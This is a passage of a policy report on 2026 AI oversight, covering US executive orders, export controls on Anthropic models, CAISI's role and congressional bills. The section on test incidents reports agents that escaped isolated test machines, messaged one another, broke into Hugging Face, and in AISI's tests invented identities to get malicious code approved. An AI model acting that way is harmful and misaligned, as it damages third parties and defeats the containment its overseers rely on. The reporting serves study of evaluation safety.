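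Financial authorities continued to cite AISI's results as evidence after the results had stopped prompting new responses. BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, used them to describe Mythos's abilities in a bulletin on financial stability. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reproduces AISI's chart of model performance in an appendix. When a parliamentary committee asked the Bank of England about the threat, Bailey (2026) cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* to show that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. The letter, dated 9 July, was also far more careful than his remark in April.

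### Was the alarm overstated?

Some critics accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they argued that AI had been getting steadily better at finding bugs for some time. In their view, Anthropic presented an ordinary step forward as an emergency, and restricting the release made the product sound more impressive.

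XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, had ten experts try the model. They called it "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But the model was weaker at practical judgement, and it did worse without access to a running copy of the software, since many flaws come from how people set up a system. It was also expensive, and XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time.

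Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's attack testing for Project Glasswing, replied that the warning was about more than one model. He expected Mythos to look "quite dumb" within a year compared with later models, some of which other developers might release openly or with poor safeguards. He also said that within weeks partners had found many thousands of flaws they judged serious, in some cases twice as many as they would normally find in a year.

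GPT-5.5 is evidence for both sides of this argument. It showed that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic had suggested and that the company had badly overestimated its lead. But it also gave defenders less time than Anthropic had promised, which made the warning more urgent. The critics had a better case against the idea that Mythos alone endangered the banking system than against the advice to repair systems quickly.

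In his July letter, Bailey agreed with the sceptics that success on a simulated network did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank, that the best models were costly to run at scale, and that people seemed to have used them mostly for defence. He did not expect these limits to last. He also warned that banks and their suppliers would have to install far more fixes, with less time to test each one, and that a faulty fix in software that many of them share could cause outages across the financial system even without an attack.

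## June to August 2026: Washington reviews, blocks and releases models

In early May 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to check new AI models before their release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By August it had set up a voluntary review, forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models temporarily and delayed an OpenAI model. White House and cabinet officials made most of these decisions in private, and CAISI, the government's evaluator, seems to have had little influence over them.

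### The cancelled signing

The plan began as a draft executive order. Fortune (2026) reported that it would have let AI companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) described the period as at least 90 days. Both described participation as voluntary. Participating companies would also have given operators of critical infrastructure early access to their models.

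Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May alongside technology executives, but he called it off a few hours beforehand, while some of them were still travelling to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him since the previous evening. One person familiar with the discussions said Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

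Some in the industry had narrower objections. They asked why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing flaws, when the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies usually did that work. They also wondered whether a company that had handed a model to Washington for 90 days could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

Lawfare argued that people who feared government meddling were wrong to welcome the delay, because officials would still want access to powerful models and, without an order, would get it through back channels.

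Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). The longest review period was now 30 days. The order includes no reason for the cut, but it fits Trump's complaint about slowing American companies down. OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview's hacking results within about three weeks that spring, so a company that waited 90 days could have lost its lead.

Under the schedule AISI set itself in 2024, the shorter period of 30 days is enough for automated tests and a short manual follow-up, but probably not for a trial with human volunteers.

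### What Executive Order 14409 does

Much of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer networks. It gave the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government systems. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to the most capable models where appropriate.

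The Treasury secretary had the same 30 days to work with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its job is to keep organisations from searching the same software at once, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. It addresses a problem that Mythos Preview had made worse, which is that AI could now find flaws much faster than people could fix them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies that a court might later order them to hand over what they had shared.

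The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. CAISI does not appear in the text. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

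The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

In the text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

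Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered, even though CAISI's mandate includes biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The last clause of the order's section on frontier models states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* repeated the point as evidence that Trump was working with industry. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and it did not remove any power the Commerce Department already had under export law.

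The table compares the order with President Biden's reporting rules.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Mainly training compute | Tests of hacking ability |
| Threshold | Public | Classified |
| What companies do | Report to the government, by law | Offer access to models, by choice |
| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

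Lawyers doubted that the new arrangement would stay entirely voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden noted that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray expected that the framework could become a standard that others had to meet if most large developers took part.

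### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

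At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, prompted by a reported weakness in the models' safeguards. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. As written, it also applied to evaluators from friendly governments. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

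The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one this broadly.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which cited two legal grounds. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

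*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds several weaknesses in this reasoning. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. The firm does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

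On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could check each organisation that used it.

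The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of almost 19 days. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to have its own technical staff work alongside them, and to provide computing power for their research. Anthropic had also strengthened Fable's safeguards, which meant blocking more harmless requests from programmers. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

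### Why the Commerce Department acted

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional budget hearing in July that the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

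He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications alongside the Commerce Department, but Commerce doesn't need their agreement to issue an is-informed letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

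Anthropic gave a very different account, saying that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It considered the weakness minor because users could get the same help from models already on the market. Anthropic argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to every company. It still wanted Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts".

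Others suspected political motives. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, since the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

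The evidence for a political motive is mixed. Only Anthropic received such a letter, and the company said rival models had similar abilities. But Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access, and within two weeks the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Officials could not ask Anthropic for a similar delay because Fable 5 was already public. Just Security pointed out that the department could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what a company had to do about it and whether other models might have the same weakness.

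Evaluators seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose the controls. When Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job, but he did not cite a particular finding. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the evaluations apparently had little effect. It also reports that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, either briefed officials on the model's technical capabilities or was briefed on them himself. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and there is no public sign that it objected then.

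CAISI may have mattered more to the decision to lift them. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would have given Lutnick a technical reason to back down, although Bessent and Wiles were also pressing him. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, its findings gave little reason to take the model off the market. But only Anthropic has described those findings publicly, and it had an interest in presenting them favourably.

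### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

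OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it had told the government which partners were taking part. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

The Commerce Department approved the wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which cites Axios. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributed the delay to government concerns about cybersecurity.

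The delay was formally voluntary, as OpenAI had broken no rule and could have refused. But when it received the request, a government order was keeping its main competitor's best model off the market. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to cooperate. Kessler himself linked cooperation to the block, replying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore risks a compulsory licence under a different law, whatever the order's final clause says about licensing.

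The delay also shows how little outsiders can learn from a private review. The extra tests may have answered a specific question about GPT-5.6, or officials may only have wanted time to finish work they had already planned. By then, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, so the public could not compare the results with the decision.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies there agreed to it.

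Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a risk to national security. That sounds broader than the criterion in Trump's order, which is hacking ability, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will share the review.

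During the review, the government will reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment and log all access to it. The developer's employees may also face limits on using it. If so, the framework would affect internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals for AI rules did not cover. It would also considerably hinder a company whose researchers rely on their best model to build the next one.

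The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that Washington worries about most. A voluntary American review could hardly have covered those anyway, because DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to hand over a model before publishing it. American companies that release open-weight models could avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

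### Whether the secrecy is justified

The order classifies the tests and, according to Axios, the threshold, but it does not classify the framework. Asked about this, the White House official said the government did not have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as AISI does with many of its own. A developer that knew them could train a model to score well, or to score badly and stay under the threshold. Publishing them could also show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous.

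Keeping the tests secret may help less than it seems to. The White House's fact sheet describes the tests as something "against which industry may assess their models". A developer that can run the tests, or gets detailed results from the government, will learn a good deal about them over several models. The tests are then better hidden from small companies and independent researchers than from the developers with the strongest reason to game them.

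Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold than for the test questions, and harder still for the procedure. AISI publishes how many tasks it used, how many tokens it allowed and how uncertain its estimates are, without revealing the questions. If the NSA set its token limit too low, it could miss dangerous models, and nobody outside the government and a few companies would be able to notice.

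Secrecy also affects competition. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that they had no chance to comment on the criteria, as they usually would on a federal standard. A large company with staff at the White House briefing can plan for a 30-day review, while a start-up may have to guess whether its model needs one. Foreign developers' own governments may also not want them to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

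People with very different views on regulation have objected to the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, compared it to a rulebook that only the companies have read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the government had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

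The government could address many of these objections without releasing any test questions. It could publish who conducts a review, how long each stage takes, the general criteria for deciding which models are covered, and how a company can challenge the result. That would also make it easier to tell whether officials had treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

### How much CAISI counts

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and had agreements with five leading developers. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical team among the strongest in Washington.

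CAISI has a small budget of about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the figure as $10 million a year, apparently without the loan. That difference is why AP puts CAISI's funding at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at about a sixth.

Neither AISI nor CAISI has legal power over a release, but Transformer considers AISI more influential, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. AISI has also had more visible results. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but a company that wants to show it takes outside testing seriously has little reason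 to leave them out.

No American official or company has to act on CAISI's findings, although Congress is considering bills to strengthen it. Trump's order gave the leading role in testing to other agencies, and some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

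The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, in an article summarised by Gizmodo, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Later accounts called this a publishing ban, but NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and CAISI and AISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July.

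These reports are compatible if the June instruction applied mainly to American models, or if officials made an exception for Chinese ones. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese and outside the new framework, and publishing their weaknesses supported the administration's case for American AI. Pressure from Congress may also have encouraged publication. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd (2026) particularly praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, and argued that the center could work alongside the NSA.

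CAISI reportedly cut back even its work on Chinese models and stopped publishing results on their censorship and propaganda. In August the congressman Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick why, pointing out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations (Khanna, 2026). By 8 November, AP was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether. The June instruction therefore did not stop all publication immediately, but the pause lasted well beyond the deadline for the framework that was supposed to explain it.

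### From the framework to the accord

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Reviews under it are also private, so outsiders cannot tell how many models have been reviewed or whether any company changed a model as a result.

On 29 September Trump signed another voluntary agreement, a one-page accord with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* lists four commitments: internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

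The accord assigns much of the checking to people the companies hire, which makes CAISI's purpose less clear. CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. It has had no permanent director since Fall resigned in July.

In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross already shared responsibility for CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. CAISI still had a role in the framework for testing models before release, and a White House official said the move would bring its leaders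 closer to decisions on AI.

That could give its findings more weight than they had in June. Critics who spoke to AP feared the White House would instead alter or tone down results to please technology companies. Without published evaluations, it would be hard to tell which had happened.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

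## July to November 2026: test escapes, self-improving AI and Congress

While officials privately finished the White House framework, Congress was getting two new kinds of evidence about AI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company, and other evaluators then found incidents in their own tests. AI companies were also using AI to do more of their research, and some of their employees asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown.

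### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of very hard hacking puzzles, on machines that it had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to get online and leave messages for each other. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to the public, also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

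The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage; security staff close some gaps and rebuild the affected system |
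| 8 July | Agents get back online and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an unusually automated attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble almost two months before the disclosure. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the attack. The team discovered it eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had told the public. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI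 Model* that Hugging Face had also gone to the police by then.

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and some credentials. Booth says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the models had behaved this way. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. More than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

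OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the puzzles. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to work out how the software scored them. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but had read online that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The difficulty of the tasks contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators need tasks that the best models fail, but an agent that rarely gives up may respond to an impossible task by looking for a solution in places it isn't allowed to access.

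### More incidents, some with a shared cause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. The company searched more than 141,000 runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

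Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had attacked a real target after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed another incident at Irregular that week. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model that mistakenly had internet access attacked the real site (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's first three incidents also happened in tests run with Irregular. Much of the trouble came from one contractor's test environments, so these disclosures are weaker evidence of an industry-wide pattern than their number suggests. In the Hugging Face case, however, the models got past controls that OpenAI had deliberately put in place.

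AISI had an incident of its own. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents had been acting outside the scope of the test since 25 July. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, which tested seven models on two cyber ranges.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI disabled all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the activity.

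Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them what they could do online, and a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within the rules.

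Those mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the test in some runs where their instructions were correct. AISI could not tell when, or to what extent, the agents had recognised that they were dealing with real people.

### When the test causes the harm

Evaluators had worried mostly about missing a dangerous capability, so they removed safeguards, supplied tools, and gave models large budgets and very hard tasks. Each choice makes a test more informative about what a determined attacker could do, but also makes an accident more likely and more serious. AISI wrote that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

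It now plans to require a reason for giving a model internet access, monitor tests as they run and check that each task has a solution. Restricting internet access may make a model seem weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands, since it can't look things up or download tools. Evaluators' access to models could also change. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and AISI depends on companies to agree to such requests.

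The incidents also expose a gap in pre-release testing. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review tied to a launch would not have covered it. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log cases of agents acting against their users' and developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain models during tests.

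### How to measure AI's share of AI research

Internal models also matter because companies use them to build their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 AI was an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies, and that some observers took this as evidence that full automation was coming.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, with figures on three things governments could track to follow AI self-improvement: how much work AI does without human review, how well models score on research tasks and how fast the company's models are improving. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises the report.

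AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. Across Google, AI's share of new code had risen from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. But these figures include code that people planned, corrected and approved. DeepMind's staff handed only 7.5% of code changes entirely to an agent in April and 11.9% in September. People still checked every change before release.

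Even very fast coding may not speed up research much. If coding takes up a share s of a project's time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

For example, if coding takes up 40% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. DeepMind still needed people to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half the tasks in the company's internal research test.

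DeepMind measured the pace of progress with an index based on 92 tests. Its models gained 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 afterwards, about 30% more. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about half a year of data since April, a real speed-up of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, a much larger speed-up, but it used different benchmarks.

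The report found no significant overall speed-up in AI research and rated the risk as low for now. It drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, which is a weak method because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) tried to measure the effect directly in a controlled trial with open-source developers. In one group, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. In a second group, the estimated reduction was 4%. METR thought the true benefit could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

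### DeepMind's two answers

Six weeks after the report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that using AI to help build new models was driving the recent leap in their capabilities (Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had made a similar claim in October, the week the company released the report. The head of DeepMind's work on self-improvement said one team had begun asking for an allowance of Argon's time instead of more chips.

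These statements could both be true. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress if the remaining problems are getting harder or if people still limit the pace. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by late November, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer evidence. But he gave no figure for the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out, and he had a reason to make Google look competitive with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's report had attributed Argon's unusually high score to more investment and computing power.

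The report is better evidence because it includes numbers that DeepMind could be wrong about, but it does not settle what will happen next. That autumn, the firm Gladstone AI surveyed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months. AISI gave the British prime minister its own judgement in November.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. They mainly argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate.

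The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Decoder. Jack Clark, who had proposed in 2021 that governments learn to measure AI progress, also signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

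Most employees did not sign the letter. An early count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) puts the share who did at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories also disagreed with one another in their published comments. Still, many of them had seen unreleased models and internal research that no legislator could see. Later that year, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, who had both signed, argued about what a shared limit should measure.

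### What the bills would do

Members of Congress had been working on AI bills well before the incidents.

| Bill | Main mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Test facilities at national laboratories, research prizes and work with allies on standards | Senators revived it in February |
| American Leadership in AI Act | A broad package that includes AI standards and evaluation | House members have proposed it |
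| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors and incident reports to CAISI | Discussion draft, June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A permanent government testing centre with voluntary agreements | House committee approved it on 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports | In two House committees since 23 July |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Data on AI's role in research, as a condition of government testing | Introduced in the House in August |
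| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, and a pause on advanced development | Introduced in September |

Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) covers the Senate proposal, and PYMNTS describes the American Leadership in AI Act. Neither focuses on the most capable models.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a testing centre in law within NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models and have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers. Its director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. That would give the centre a role in decisions like those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, where CAISI seems to have had little influence.

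But the director would have no power to make or enforce rules. The centre could publish its assessments, though it would need a developer's consent to reveal information the developer had supplied. No government could use that information to regulate the developer. The bill authorises $20 million a year, less than a quarter of what the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs for its existing work. The law would expire after five years. The American Institute of Physics's record of the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no progress after the committee stage as of 18 November.

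The draft Great American AI Act would go further by requiring large developers to hire auditors licensed by the director of CAISI. The auditors would check developers' compliance and judge whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately (DLA Piper, 2026). The draft defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California's SB 53 does (Cybersecurity Dive).

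Two of its supporters, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to have independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a co-sponsor cited the escape in a statement from Obernolte's office. The escape gave them a timely argument, but it cannot have prompted the proposal, which they had drafted in June. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

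### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill most closely tied to the new evidence. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they presented it as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier". They also cited the July escape, which they said no federal agency had been able to foresee.

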